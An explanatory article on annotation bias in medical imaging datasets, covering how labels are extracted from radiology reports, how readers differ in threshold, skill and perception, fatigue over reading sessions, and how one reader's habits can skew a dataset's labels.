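# Annotation bias in medical imaging datasets labelled by a single radiologist, and whether double reading removes it

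## How medical scans get their labels

Annotation bias is systematic error in the labels that people attach to data. In medical imaging, a label is the finding, grade or outline that goes with a scan, such as "pneumonia present" or a line around a tumour. To train diagnostic software, an algorithm uses thousands of labelled scans to adjust a model until the model can produce the label from the image alone. If the labels are systematically wrong, the model will tend to repeat the error. The person who labels a scan is called the reader, and is usually a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans. Readers often disagree, and many datasets hold only one reader's opinion of each scan. Some hospitals and screening programmes add a second reader to guard against a single reader's mistakes. Whether a second reader would also correct the errors in a dataset depends on what kind of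 mistakes the first one made.

### From a chest radiograph to a row of labels

*MIMIC-CXR* (2019) describes a public research collection of 227,835 chest X-ray examinations of emergency patients at the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2011 to 2016. Each examination has one report from routine care. A radiologist looks at the images alongside a short note on the patient's condition and any earlier scans, then dictates the report to voice-recognition software. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues removed the electronic signatures and clinicians' names to protect privacy, so researchers who use the collection cannot tell which reports came from the same reader.

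Radiology reports are written in prose, so they have to be converted into numerical labels before they can be used to train a model. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, did this with two programs. One was the CheXpert labeler, which Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, had built for a Stanford collection of 224,316 radiographs. The labeler first finds mentions of 14 observations, using a list of phrases that radiologists compiled, and then applies grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. It labels an observation positive (1) if any mention is positive, uncertain (u) if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative (0) if every mention is negative. If the report never mentions an observation, its label is left blank.

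One of the Boston reports comes out like this:

| The radiologist's words, in paraphrase | Observation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Heart size at the upper end of normal | Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0 |
| Opacities (white areas) at both lung bases | Lung opacity | 1 |
| They could be collapsed lung tissue | Atelectasis | u |
| Infection on top of that is possible | Pneumonia | u |
| Mild congestion of the vessels | Oedema (fluid in the lung) | u |
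| A small effusion on the right, if any | Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 1 |
| No mention | The other eight observations | blank |

The radiologist's "if any" is lost, so the effusion now looks as certain as the opacities. Whoever trains the model must still decide how to treat the u's and the blanks. Irvin and colleagues tried leaving out the uncertain labels, counting them all as 0 and counting them all as 1, among other schemes. The choice matters a lot for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), because 12.78% of their training studies were uncertain and only 6.78% positive. Blanks are even more common. About three-quarters of the Boston training studies have no label for pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung), and developers often take a blank to mean "absent".

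Language models have begun to replace the hand-written rules. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, used one model to extract abnormal findings from 13,735 reports and another to map them onto 12 labels. A better extractor copies what the radiologist wrote more faithfully, but it cannot add a second radiologist's reading of the scan.

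Most labels that software extracts from radiology reports rest on a single reading, because scans are usually not read twice. Geijer and Geijer (2018), in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*, cite a survey in which Norwegian radiologists put the share of studies with a double reading at 33%. Screening is the main exception. European guidelines call for two independent readers of each screening mammogram, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) note in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening* describes a Japanese programme in which two physicians interpreted each of 320,329 chest examinations. In a teaching hospital, a specialist may also correct a trainee's draft report, but this is not an independent second reading because the specialist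 has seen the draft.

### Labels made for the dataset

In the other two routes, people look at the scans specifically to label them for the dataset. Outlines nearly always have to be made this way, because clinical reports don't contain them. *A large annotated medical image dataset* (Simpson, Antonelli and colleagues, 2019) describes the ten collections behind the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a competition for outlining software. In one, "an expert abdominal radiologist" outlined the pancreas and its tumour or cyst, slice by slice, in 420 CT scans. An expert thoracic radiologist marked the tumours in 96 lung scans, and a body-imaging specialist did the same for 190 colon cancers. The fetal brain collection in *An automatic multi-tissue human fetal brain segmentation benchmark* (2020) likewise uses a single outline per brain, not a consensus of several. Three annotators outlined the same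 brain in only nine cases.

When several readers label each scan, the number of scans is small. Irvin and colleagues had three radiologists label the 200 studies used for tuning their models and five label the 500 used for the final test, but they took the labels for the huge training set from reports. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, three chest specialists labelled 420 radiographs from another large public collection. Wei and colleagues had 17 specialists, three to a film, check the software's suggestions on 1,000 films, and kept 200. Developers tend to use their experts' time on the test set and rely on one opinion for the training labels.

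### Two meanings of "a single radiologist"

*RSNA Pulmonary Embolism Detection (RSNA-PED) Dataset* (Colak, Kitamura and colleagues, 2021) is the Radiological Society of North America's description of its dataset of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It states that "a single individual" annotated the training portion, but it also credits the annotations to a large group of thoracic radiologists. These statements can both be true if each scan had one annotator and different radiologists annotated different scans.

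When one reader labels a whole dataset, as appears to be the case for the 420 pancreases, judging by the wording, that reader's habits affect every scan. When each scan goes once to one of many readers, every label is still one person's opinion, but the habits behind the labels vary from scan to scan. The RSNA's brain haemorrhage collection is of this second kind. *RSNA Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection (RSNA-IHD) Dataset* (Flanders, Prevedello and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 60 volunteer readers for over 25,000 scans, with two further readers only for the validation and test scans. The RSNA's pneumonia collection is largely of this kind too. *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three radiologists read only 4,527 of its 30,000 films. Labels from a big hospital's reports also come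 from many readers, whose names the user never learns.

Some datasets fall between single and double reading. For the 767 MRI scans in *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning* (2024), five radiologists drew the outlines, one at each of five centres, and a senior colleague checked them. Differences between the readers are therefore mixed with differences between the hospitals' scanners and patients. Publications do not always give enough detail to show how many people read each scan. *Automatic segmentation of prostate zonal anatomy on MRI*, a review of 33 studies, counted 22 with more than one reader, but some of those teams had divided the scans among the readers, and seven studies did not report how the reading was done.

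### Scoring readers and comparing them

The reference standard is the set of labels against which other labels are checked, whether it comes from a biopsy, a panel or another radiologist. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or model labels positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases it labels negative. Kulkarni, Gawali and Kharat (2021), in *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models*, give an example with 100 cases, 10 of them diseased. The model detects 5 of the 10, for a sensitivity of 0.50, and correctly labels 80 of the 90 healthy cases negative, for a specificity of 0.89. If the reference standard was wrong about two of the five missed cases, and those patients were in fact healthy, the same model's sensitivity would be 5 out of 8, or 0.63.

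Both figures depend on the reading threshold, which is how strong the evidence must be before a reader calls a finding present. Suppose five scans show evidence of 30, 45, 60, 65 and 80 on a scale of 100. A reader with a threshold of 50 calls three of them positive, while a colleague who sees the same evidence but has a threshold of 70 calls only one positive.

Comparing two readers with each other needs no reference standard. If both call 10 scans out of 100 positive and 80 negative, and they split the remaining 10 disagreements evenly, they agree on 90%. Much of that agreement would have come by luck, because each calls only 15 scans positive. Two people handing out labels at random at that rate would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 74.5% of scans. Kappa measures the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

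kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If each reader had called half the scans positive, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80, so kappas for rare and common findings cannot be compared directly. Wei and colleagues compared each specialist with the majority and got a kappa of 0.81 for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest) but 0.48 for airspace opacity.

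Agreement between two outlines is usually measured with the Dice score, which is twice the overlapping area divided by the sum of the two areas, so identical outlines score 1. If one reader's tumour covers 100 pixels, another's covers 80, and they share 72, the score is 144 / 180 = 0.80. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (2022) cites a multiple sclerosis dataset in which seven experts' median scores against their consensus ranged from 0.66 to 0.76.

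### Four parts of label error

None of these measures tells where a wrong label came from. It helps to think of the reader as forming an impression of how strong the evidence is, and of that impression as a sum:

impression = truth + shared error + reader offset + reader-by-case error + occasion error

The label follows from comparing the impression with the reading threshold.

Shared error is error that most or all readers make on the same scan. For example, some lung nodules, small round spots that can be early cancers, are easy to see on CT but almost invisible on a radiograph, so everyone who reads the radiograph calls it clear.

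Reader offset is one reader's consistent bias across all scans. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, traced most disagreement over enlarged hearts to differences in readers' thresholds. A radiologist with a low threshold will report too many enlarged hearts in all types of patients. A tendency to overestimate heart size has the same effect on the labels, so both count as offset.

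Reader-by-case error is also specific to one reader, but it appears only on certain kinds of scan. Duggan and colleagues describe opacities that are clearly visible but may be either infection or fluid. A reader might agree with other readers on most films but habitually call such an opacity infection when the patient is in intensive care. Offset and reader-by-case error together make up reader bias.

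Occasion error is the part of a label's error that changes when the same person reads the same scan again. For example, a radiologist might miss a faint rib fracture at the end of a long list but spot it immediately a month later. *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme* tested for this error by having six radiologists annotate 100 chest radiographs twice, at least three weeks apart. The error can be small or large. In *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, one radiologist scored films from two public datasets twice and matched the earlier scores on 184 of 200 films from one dataset and 112 of 200 from the other.

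A single label is not enough to tell whether an error comes from that particular reading, the radiologist's own bias, or a mistake that other radiologists would also make. Repeat readings by the same radiologist reveal errors that vary from one reading to the next, and readings by other radiologists reveal individual bias. Detecting errors that all the readers share requires evidence from outside the scan, such as a later CT or a biopsy.

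When one reader labels a whole dataset, only occasion error behaves like random noise. Suppose a reader estimates the width of the heart as a fraction of the width of the chest, and is always 0.02 too high, with a further slip of up to 0.03 in either direction that varies between sittings. Over 10,000 films, the slips nearly cancel and the average error is about 0.02. Another 10,000 films from the same reader would bring the average closer to 0.02 but would not remove the error. The slips are unrelated to anything in the image, so a model has no pattern to learn from them. But if the reader adds a further 0.03 for patients who were lying down, that error recurs on every such film, and a model can learn it along with the anatomy because the film often shows how the patient was positioned. Shared error recurs in the same way.

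Random labelling errors still do harm. If they reverse 4% of the labels in a set of 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease, 38 healthy scans are labelled diseased and only 2 diseased scans are labelled healthy.

When many radiologists label a dataset and scans are assigned to them at random, each reader's consistent bias acts partly like random noise, because nothing in the image indicates who read it. This no longer holds if the chest specialist gets all the difficult scans or if each hospital labels its own.

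### Adding readers, and what they cost

In double reading, two readers interpret the same scan, with a rule for handling disagreements. In screening, one positive reading is often enough to count the scan as positive. The reading is blinded if neither reader sees the other's opinion. In arbitration, a further reader or group decides the scans on which the two disagree. A majority vote uses the answer that most readers gave independently. In adjudication, the readers review their disagreements, seeing each other's labels and comments, until they settle on a final label. These terms are not used consistently. Duggan and colleagues give "arbitration" as another name for adjudication, whereas Geijer and Geijer use it only for the third reader's ruling.

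An experienced radiologist needs about 25 minutes to outline one pancreas from scratch, according to *Large-Scale Multi-Center CT and MRI Segmentation of Pancreas with Deep Learning*. At that pace, outlining 420 scans takes 175 hours, and producing three independent sets of outlines takes 525. Kulkarni and colleagues call expert annotation exorbitantly expensive in many cases, point to a worldwide shortage of radiologists, and observe that annotation projects generally use one reader. *Effect of Radiology Report Labeler Quality on Deep Learning Models* (2021) cites the same expense as the reason for training on labels taken from radiology reports, which hospitals have already paid for. *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for studies of outlining software, says that one set of outlines per patient may be enough for training, but asks for several experts, typically at least three, for testing.

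## How radiologists differ from one another

Two radiologists may label the same scan differently because they have different thresholds for calling a scan abnormal. One may also be worse at telling diseased scans from healthy ones, or may misjudge a particular kind of image that the other judges correctly. The labels alone are not enough to identify the cause. A radiologist who reports more pneumonia than a colleague could have a lower threshold, less skill, or sicker patients. To rule out differences between patients, researchers either give every reader the same scans or look for hospitals that assign scans to readers almost at random.

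### Threshold and skill

In the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals, a chest X-ray typically goes to whichever radiologist is on call. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2019) used this to compare 3,199 radiologists, analysing 4,663,840 of about 5.5 million X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015. Economists call this assignment quasi-random because, although it isn't strictly random, radiologists should get similar patients among those who come to the same place at about the same time. Chan and colleagues checked this against 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances across all 104 local hospital groups and almost none in a subset of 44, where their main result was just as strong.

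In one study of pneumonia diagnosis, researchers counted a patient as diagnosed if the records showed pneumonia within 12 hours of the X-ray order, and as missed if a diagnosis appeared only later, within ten days. They also adjusted for the estimated one-third of X-rays that doctors had ordered for another reason, such as a suspected rib fracture. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raised the chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Miss rates varied far more in proportion, from 0.2% of patients at the 10th percentile to 1.8% at the 90th.

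Chan and colleagues found that the radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it. For each extra percentage point in the diagnosis rate, the miss rate rose by about 0.29 of a point. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would have missed less, because lowering a threshold only turns negatives into positives. The radiologists who diagnosed most must therefore have been worse, on the whole, at telling pneumonia from everything else.

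A less skilled radiologist is more often unsure, and has reason to diagnose pneumonia when in doubt, because sending someone home with untreated pneumonia is worse than giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Chan and colleagues built a statistical model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's true condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal passes a threshold. They estimated that the signal's correlation with the truth was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 for one at the 90th. On average, the radiologists behaved as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. The less skilled ones mostly set lower thresholds, but this only partly made up for the cases their lower skill caused them to miss.

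Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray, 50 of them have pneumonia, and someone tries to correct only the threshold.

| Reader | Called positive | Pneumonia found | Pneumonia missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, more skilled | 90 | 45 | 5 | 45 |
| B, less skilled | 120 | 38 | 12 | 82 |
| B with a higher threshold | 90 | 34 | 16 | 56 |

After B raises the threshold, the two readers call the same number of patients positive. B has fewer false alarms than before but misses four more pneumonias, and 72 of B's labels are still wrong, compared with 50 of A's. Checking only whether a dataset's readers reported pneumonia at the same rate would not reveal this difference in accuracy.

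Chan and colleagues simulated holding every radiologist to the single threshold that would most benefit patients. For every 100 cases of pneumonia, false alarms fell from about 127 to 123 and misses rose from 19.4 to 20.0, which left patients no better off overall. In further simulations, giving everyone average skill cut the variation in miss rates by 78% and in diagnosis rates by 39%. Giving everyone the same aversion to misses cut the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% but had no significant effect on miss rates. Thresholds therefore vary partly for reasons other than skill, but most of the difference in missed disease comes from skill.

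The radiologist and the treating doctor jointly decided the diagnosis in these records, so the percentages don't apply directly to labels taken from radiology reports. Because each X-ray was read only once, the data cannot separate the noise in a radiologist's signal into occasion error and reader-by-case error.

### Where "dense" begins

Thresholds differ most visibly when readers have to divide something continuous, such as breast density, into categories. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram and can hide a tumour, so radiologists grade it by eye in four categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense, and the top two count as "dense". *Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* (Destounis, Arieno and colleagues, 2017) reviews a study of 83 radiologists in three American health networks. The median radiologist rated 38.7% of mammograms as dense,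 but one rated only 6.3% as dense and another 84.5%. If those two graded the same women at those rates, they would disagree about whether the tissue was dense in at least 78 of every 100.

Differences between the patients explain little of this variation. Adjusting for the women's age, ethnicity and body mass index hardly narrowed it, and the radiologists with the lowest and highest rates both worked in the same network, in Vermont. The middle half of the radiologists rated between 28.9% and 50.9% of mammograms as dense, which is still a wide range but much narrower than the full one.

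The same study followed women who came back for another mammogram, on average 1.2 years later. When the same radiologist graded both, 10% of the women moved between dense and non-dense. When a different radiologist graded the second one, 17.2% did. The 10% includes both the radiologist's own inconsistency and real change, because breasts tend to become less dense with age. Changing the radiologist added roughly seven percentage points.

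In *Comparing Visually Assessed BI-RADS Breast Density and Automated Volumetric Breast Density Software*, three radiologists graded the same 992 women, so differences between their results cannot come from differences between patients. They classed similar shares of the women as having dense breasts, at 38%, 42% and 45%. But one radiologist put 5.5% of the women in the top density category, another 12.2% and the third 17.9%. How much readers seem to differ therefore depends on which category boundary is used. Each radiologist also graded 250 of the women a second time. The one who used the top category most gave the same grade again in 62.8% of cases, while the one who used it least did so in 84.8%.

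In *Inter-observer agreement in visual analogue scale assessment of percentage breast density*, Sergeant, Wilson and colleagues (2013) had 12 experienced readers estimate the density of 120 cases by marking a point on a line from 0 to 100% rather than choosing a category. They then averaged the differences between the scores of each pair of readers. The average difference ranged from 0.76 percentage points for the closest pair to 28.58 for the furthest apart.

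Adding 28.58 points to all of the lower reader's scores would remove the average gap between the two readers, but the gap would still vary from woman to woman. Sergeant and colleagues calculated the range that should contain 95% of a pair's individual differences, and for this pair it ran from −59.13 to 1.97. Adding 28.58 shifts the range to about −31 to +31, so the two readers could still be 30 points apart on the same mammogram. The correction removes the difference in reader offset but leaves reader-by-case error and occasion error unchanged.

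Some disagreement comes from the instructions and not from the people. The fourth edition of the American grading system, BI-RADS, tied its categories to percentages of dense tissue. The fifth dropped the percentages and asks, among other things, whether tissue is "sufficiently dense to obscure small masses", which leaves more to the reader's judgement. Destounis and colleagues cite a study in which agreement between readers fell from a weighted kappa of 0.65 to 0.57 when they changed editions. (Two of the review's authors work for a company that makes software for measuring density, so they have an interest in the shortcomings of visual grading, but the figures come from other groups.)

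### Seeing the same image differently

Two radiologists with equal skill and the same threshold could still disagree in a predictable way if each consistently misperceived certain images. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* (2022) describes two experiments that tested for such misperceptions.

For the first experiment, the researchers drew three imaginary tumours and used software to morph each into the next, producing a series of 147 grey blobs. A radiologist saw one blob on a real mammogram for half a second, followed by a screen of visual noise. Another blob then appeared, and the radiologist used the arrow keys to move it through the series until it matched the first. Each radiologist did this 255 times. Every error had a direction and a size, so the researchers could chart how each radiologist misjudged each part of the series. They recruited 15 radiologists at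 a conference, and 13 finished.

To see whether the errors were stable, the researchers randomly split each radiologist's trials into two halves and correlated the errors in one half with the errors in the other. The average correlation was 0.37. When they compared one radiologist's half with a half from a colleague, it was 0.22. If the errors had been random slips, both figures would have been close to zero, and if everyone had misjudged the blobs in the same way, they would have been equal. The radiologists therefore had biases of their own, along with some that they shared. A correlation of 0.37 is modest, but each half contained only two or three trials per group, even after the researchers had grouped neighbouring blobs in threes.

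Eleven students with no medical training did the same task. They matched the blobs about as accurately as the radiologists did, but their errors were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.30 within individual students and 0.17 between students. Professional experience had apparently not made the radiologists better at this unfamiliar task, though it may have made their errors more consistent. Closer attention by the radiologists could also explain the difference, but the researchers thought this unlikely because the two groups were equally accurate.

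The second experiment used more lifelike images. Seven radiologists rated 100 images of lesions on CT from 0 (fake) to 10 (real). Half were real and half were produced by a generative adversarial network, a type of software that learns to imitate images. The radiologists could barely tell them apart. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers rescaled each radiologist's ratings to run from 0 to 10 before measuring the errors. On 39 images that each radiologist rated twice, the correlation between a radiologist's errors in the two ratings was 0.56, and the correlation with colleagues' errors was again 0.22.

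The rescaling removes much of a reader's general tendency to rate high or low, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.22 points to reader-by-case error. The 0.22 was clearly above chance in both experiments, so readers shared some of the error.

The experiments tested small groups of seven and 13 radiologists, who made no diagnoses. Their tasks were remembering the outline of a blob and spotting a fake, which are both quite different from reading a scan. The experiments are good evidence that radiologists have stable personal biases in perception, but they don't measure how many clinical labels such biases would change.

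In a much larger dermatology study, *Association between Proficiency and Idiosyncratic Biases in Medical Image Perception*, Ren, Vignoud and colleagues (2024) analysed about 750,000 judgements of whether a skin lesion was malignant, made by 1,173 people, some with medical training. They used software to group 7,818 images by resemblance and found that people differed in which groups they tended to get wrong. More proficient observers agreed with one another more overall, but their personal biases were stronger on the most ambiguous images. The conference abstract reporting these results does not give effect sizes. If the same is true of radiologists, choosing more proficient readers for a dataset would reduce disagreement more on ordinary scans than on difficult ones.

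### Training, volume and years of practice

Research offers only limited help in judging from a CV which readers to trust when recruiting for a dataset.

Molins, Macià and colleagues (2008), in *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, asked 28 Spanish radiologists to read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and specificity from 34% to 85%. The seven radiologists who did not read mammograms routinely found about the same share of the cancers as the other 21 (84% against 85%), but correctly cleared only 56% of the healthy women, against 66%. Regular practice therefore seems to help, at least in avoiding false alarms.

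Beyond that point, more practice made no detectable difference to accuracy. Routine readers who interpreted over 5,000 mammograms a year were no more accurate than those who interpreted fewer, and those with over ten years' experience were no more accurate than those with less. Earlier studies disagree about whether reading more mammograms improves accuracy. Molins and colleagues cite two that concluded it would, two that found volume unimportant, and a review by the US Institute of Medicine that could not establish a clear relationship. With only 21 routine readers, their study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

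Sensitivity and specificity varied with radiologists' age and specialisation, but the differences look more like differences in threshold than in skill. Radiologists over 45 had a higher specificity than younger ones (68% against 58%) and a lower sensitivity (81% against 90%). Those who spent more than a quarter of their working hours on breast imaging had a higher sensitivity than the rest (86% against 78%) and a lower specificity (65% against 70%). In both comparisons, the group with the higher sensitivity had the lower specificity, as happens when thresholds differ. When Molins and colleagues adjusted for the other factors, neither age nor specialisation was significantly associated with overall accuracy.

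Radiologists who routinely learned the outcomes of the women they had recalled had higher specificity after the same adjustment. This is plausible, since people usually correct a bad threshold through feedback, but the comparison group included only three radiologists who received no feedback.

The veterans' hospital records suggest a stronger link between experience and skill than the Spanish results do. Chan and colleagues estimated that older radiologists were more skilled at diagnosing pneumonia, as were those for whom chest X-rays made up a larger share of their work. The more skilled radiologists also spent longer on each report and wrote shorter ones, while the ranking of their medical school made little difference. These are only associations, and departments may send more chest X-rays to the people who are already good at reading them. The Spanish results may differ because the task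 was different or because the veterans' hospital data covered far more radiologists. Even in the veterans' hospitals, radiologists of the same age and specialisation varied a great deal, so seniority is a poor guide to how any one person will label.

Training for the specific task can help. Destounis and colleagues cite a study in which instruction in grading breast density raised readers' accuracy from 65% to 72%. More than a quarter of the grades were still wrong by the study's own standard.

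Fear of lawsuits is another possible influence, since a radiologist who worries about being sued for a missed cancer might lower their threshold. *Concerns about medical malpractice suits may lead to more diagnostic mammograms*, a US government summary of a 2005 paper, reports a survey of 124 radiologists in which 76% were concerned about the effect of malpractice suits on mammography, and 58.5% believed their concern had moderately or greatly increased the number of biopsies they recommended. *Breast rads believe malpractice fears prompt more recalls*, an interview with the survey's lead author on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports no direct association between radiologists' stated concerns and how often they recalled women for further tests. Both findings may be right, because recommending a biopsy is a different decision from recalling someone for more images. But the evidence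 that fear of lawsuits changes thresholds is mostly radiologists' own impressions.

### The previous case and the long session

Readers also change over the course of a session. *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists* (Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues, 2021) is the original source of the blob-matching data. It tested whether the last image a radiologist saw affects how the next one looks, an effect psychologists call serial dependence. When two successive blobs were fairly similar, the radiologist's answer moved towards the earlier one by about 13% of the difference between them. Twelve of the 13 radiologists showed this effect. It was absent when the two blobs had appeared on opposite sides of the screen, and it faded after about ten seconds.

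As a check, Manassi and colleagues tested whether the next blob, which the radiologist had not yet seen, also appeared to influence the answer. It did not, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of the analysis. The effect may not occur in clinical work, however, because radiologists look at a mammogram for longer than half a second. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which longer exposure had the reverse effect, and people who had seen a run of fatty breast images saw an intermediate one as denser than it was. A radiologist who labels hundreds of similar scans in quick succession could be subject to either effect.

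Real screening provides evidence of slower changes. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, studied the mammograms of 1,069,566 women in England, read by 360 specialists. The specialists recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session, 3.99% by the 40th woman, 3.69% by the 100th, and 3.24% by the 200th without a break of at least 20 minutes. They also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55, but the share of cancers they found did not fall. Breaks partly reset the recall rate, which started at about 5% at the beginning of a working day and at 4.7% when shorter breaks were included.

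Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found the same decline in recall when they compared sessions of similar minimum length. They did this because readers decided for themselves when to stop. If those who recall few women also work for longer, they will account for most of the readings late in a session, and recall will appear to decline even if no reader changes. Easier cases late in the session do not explain the decline either, because for about half of the women the two readers went through the batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on.

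The most likely explanation is that readers' threshold for recall rises during a session. English readers start out so cautious that the women they stop recalling mostly have very slight signs, and few of them have cancer. In a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, detection did fall slightly, by 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women over the first 100 cases, while false alarms fell by 10 per 1,000.

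The English data came from a randomised trial that tested whether reversing the order in which the second reader viewed the cases would catch more cancers, since one reader might then be fresh when the other was tired. According to a summary by the NIHR, a British funder of health research, the detection rate was 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. Readers disagreed about 3.43% of women in one arm and 3.48% in the other. Over batches of about 40 women, the drift was evidently too small to affect these outcomes.

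Laboratory studies have been less reassuring. In *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014) reanalysed six experiments, each with 8 to 22 readers and a high proportion of abnormal scans, and reported that detection declined as the session went on. Labelling scans for a dataset may resemble these experiments more than it resembles screening, because no patient is waiting for the result and collections for training models often contain much more disease than screening scans do. A reader whose threshold for marking a finding rises during a session therefore has more findings to miss.

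## How one reader's habits enter a dataset

A radiologist's habits reach a dataset's labels through several steps. Someone decides which scans the radiologist reads. The radiologist knows something about the patient and writes down part of what the scan shows. A person or a program then converts those written findings into labels. Each step can change how much a habit affects the labels, and for which patients.

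### Who reads which scans

In the veterans' emergency departments, each radiologist's habits affected a similar mix of patients. Suppose instead that one radiologist reads a hospital's intensive care films and another reads those from its outpatient clinic. If the first tends to call any haze at the base of the lungs an infection, that error will appear only in the labels of very ill patients. Their films also look different, because the patients are often lying down, the X-ray machine is portable, and breathing tubes and drains are visible. The infection label will therefore be correlated with all of these features, even if infection is no more common in intensive care than in the clinic.

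The same thing can happen between hospitals. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 10,000 films, and 1,000 patients at each have pneumonia. One radiologist labels all of A's films and another labels all of B's.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Radiologist's sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Radiologist's specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Pneumonias labelled positive | 900 | 700 |
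| Other patients labelled positive | 450 | 90 |
| All positive labels | 1,350 (13.5%) | 790 (7.9%) |

Judging by the labels alone, pneumonia would seem 1.7 times as common at hospital A. If each radiologist had labelled a random half of each hospital's films, about 10.7% of the labels would have been positive at both. About 940 of the 20,000 labels would have been wrong either way, but the errors would not have depended on which hospital a film came from.

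Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, call this an annotation disparity, meaning that annotators label different groups by different criteria. It can look like a prevalence disparity, in which one group really has more of the disease, but it needs a different remedy. If pneumonia really were under-represented in hospital B's data, a developer could reasonably show the model B's positive films more often. Here, doing so would leave the 300 pneumonias that B's radiologist labelled negative still mislabelled. Jones and colleagues warn that a statistical correction requires assumptions about the errors that may be too strong to justify, and suggest relabelling the data by one consistent policy.

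Careful readers can still use different criteria. *Rethinking Generalization* (2022) gives the example of two hospitals outlining the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. One draws many small outlines because it wants to count the lesions, while the other draws fewer, larger ones because it wants to measure their volume. Each set of outlines suits its purpose, but a model trained on one would score badly on the other even if the scans were alike.

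A link between reader and hospital matters because scans usually carry traces of where they came from. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained a model that could almost always identify which public collection a chest film belonged to from the image alone. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) found that differences between scanner manufacturers could affect how well a model detected artificial spheres, inserted into head CT scans from two Boston hospitals to imitate tumours.

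### What the radiologist knows and writes down

A radiologist writes a report to answer a doctor's question about a patient, not to list everything on the film. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, measured how much difference this makes, using the 500 studies of the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists labelled the films without seeing reports or patient records, and the majority decided each label. Another radiologist labelled the same studies using only the "impression", the summary at the end of each report. Because a radiologist extracted these labels, software errors did not affect the comparison.

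| Finding | Positive on film, negative from report | Negative on film, positive from report |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 101 | 15 |
| Lung opacity | 100 | 50 |
| Atelectasis | 75 | 31 |
| Tubes, lines and other devices | 53 | 13 |
| Oedema | 26 | 49 |
| Consolidation | 16 | 17 |
| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 |
| Fracture | 3 | 21 |

If the disagreements came only from random slips, the two columns would be roughly equal, as they are for consolidation. For most of the other findings, one column is much larger than the other.

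The five radiologists saw an enlarged heart on 151 films, and for 101 of those the report gave no sign of it. Jain and colleagues asked a radiologist to look into the disagreements. The radiologist explained that intensive care patients are X-rayed repeatedly, and that reports often don't mention an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In other cases, the reporting radiologist had described the heart in the body of the report but left it out of the impression. If the developer counts the blank as negative, a heart already known to be enlarged enters the dataset as normal.

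These omissions are spread unevenly across patients. In a statistical analysis of the same 500 studies, the odds of a medical device appearing on the film were 0.28 times as high when the report mentioned atelectasis as when it didn't. Jain and colleagues suggest that radiologists see little use in mentioning atelectasis in intensive care patients, who are the ones with tubes and lines. If so, a model would train on many films that show both atelectasis and a breathing tube but are labelled as having no atelectasis.

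Radiologists' reports tend to record effusions and oedema more often than someone reading only the latest film would, because the reporting radiologist often had earlier films. Phrases such as "trace residual" and "nearly resolved" describe a change since the last examination, and the latest film alone may not show enough fluid to be called positive. The report may well be right about the patient, since its writer had more evidence, but the label then describes something that the film barely shows. The patient's history can also influence what a radiologist sees in an ambiguous film.

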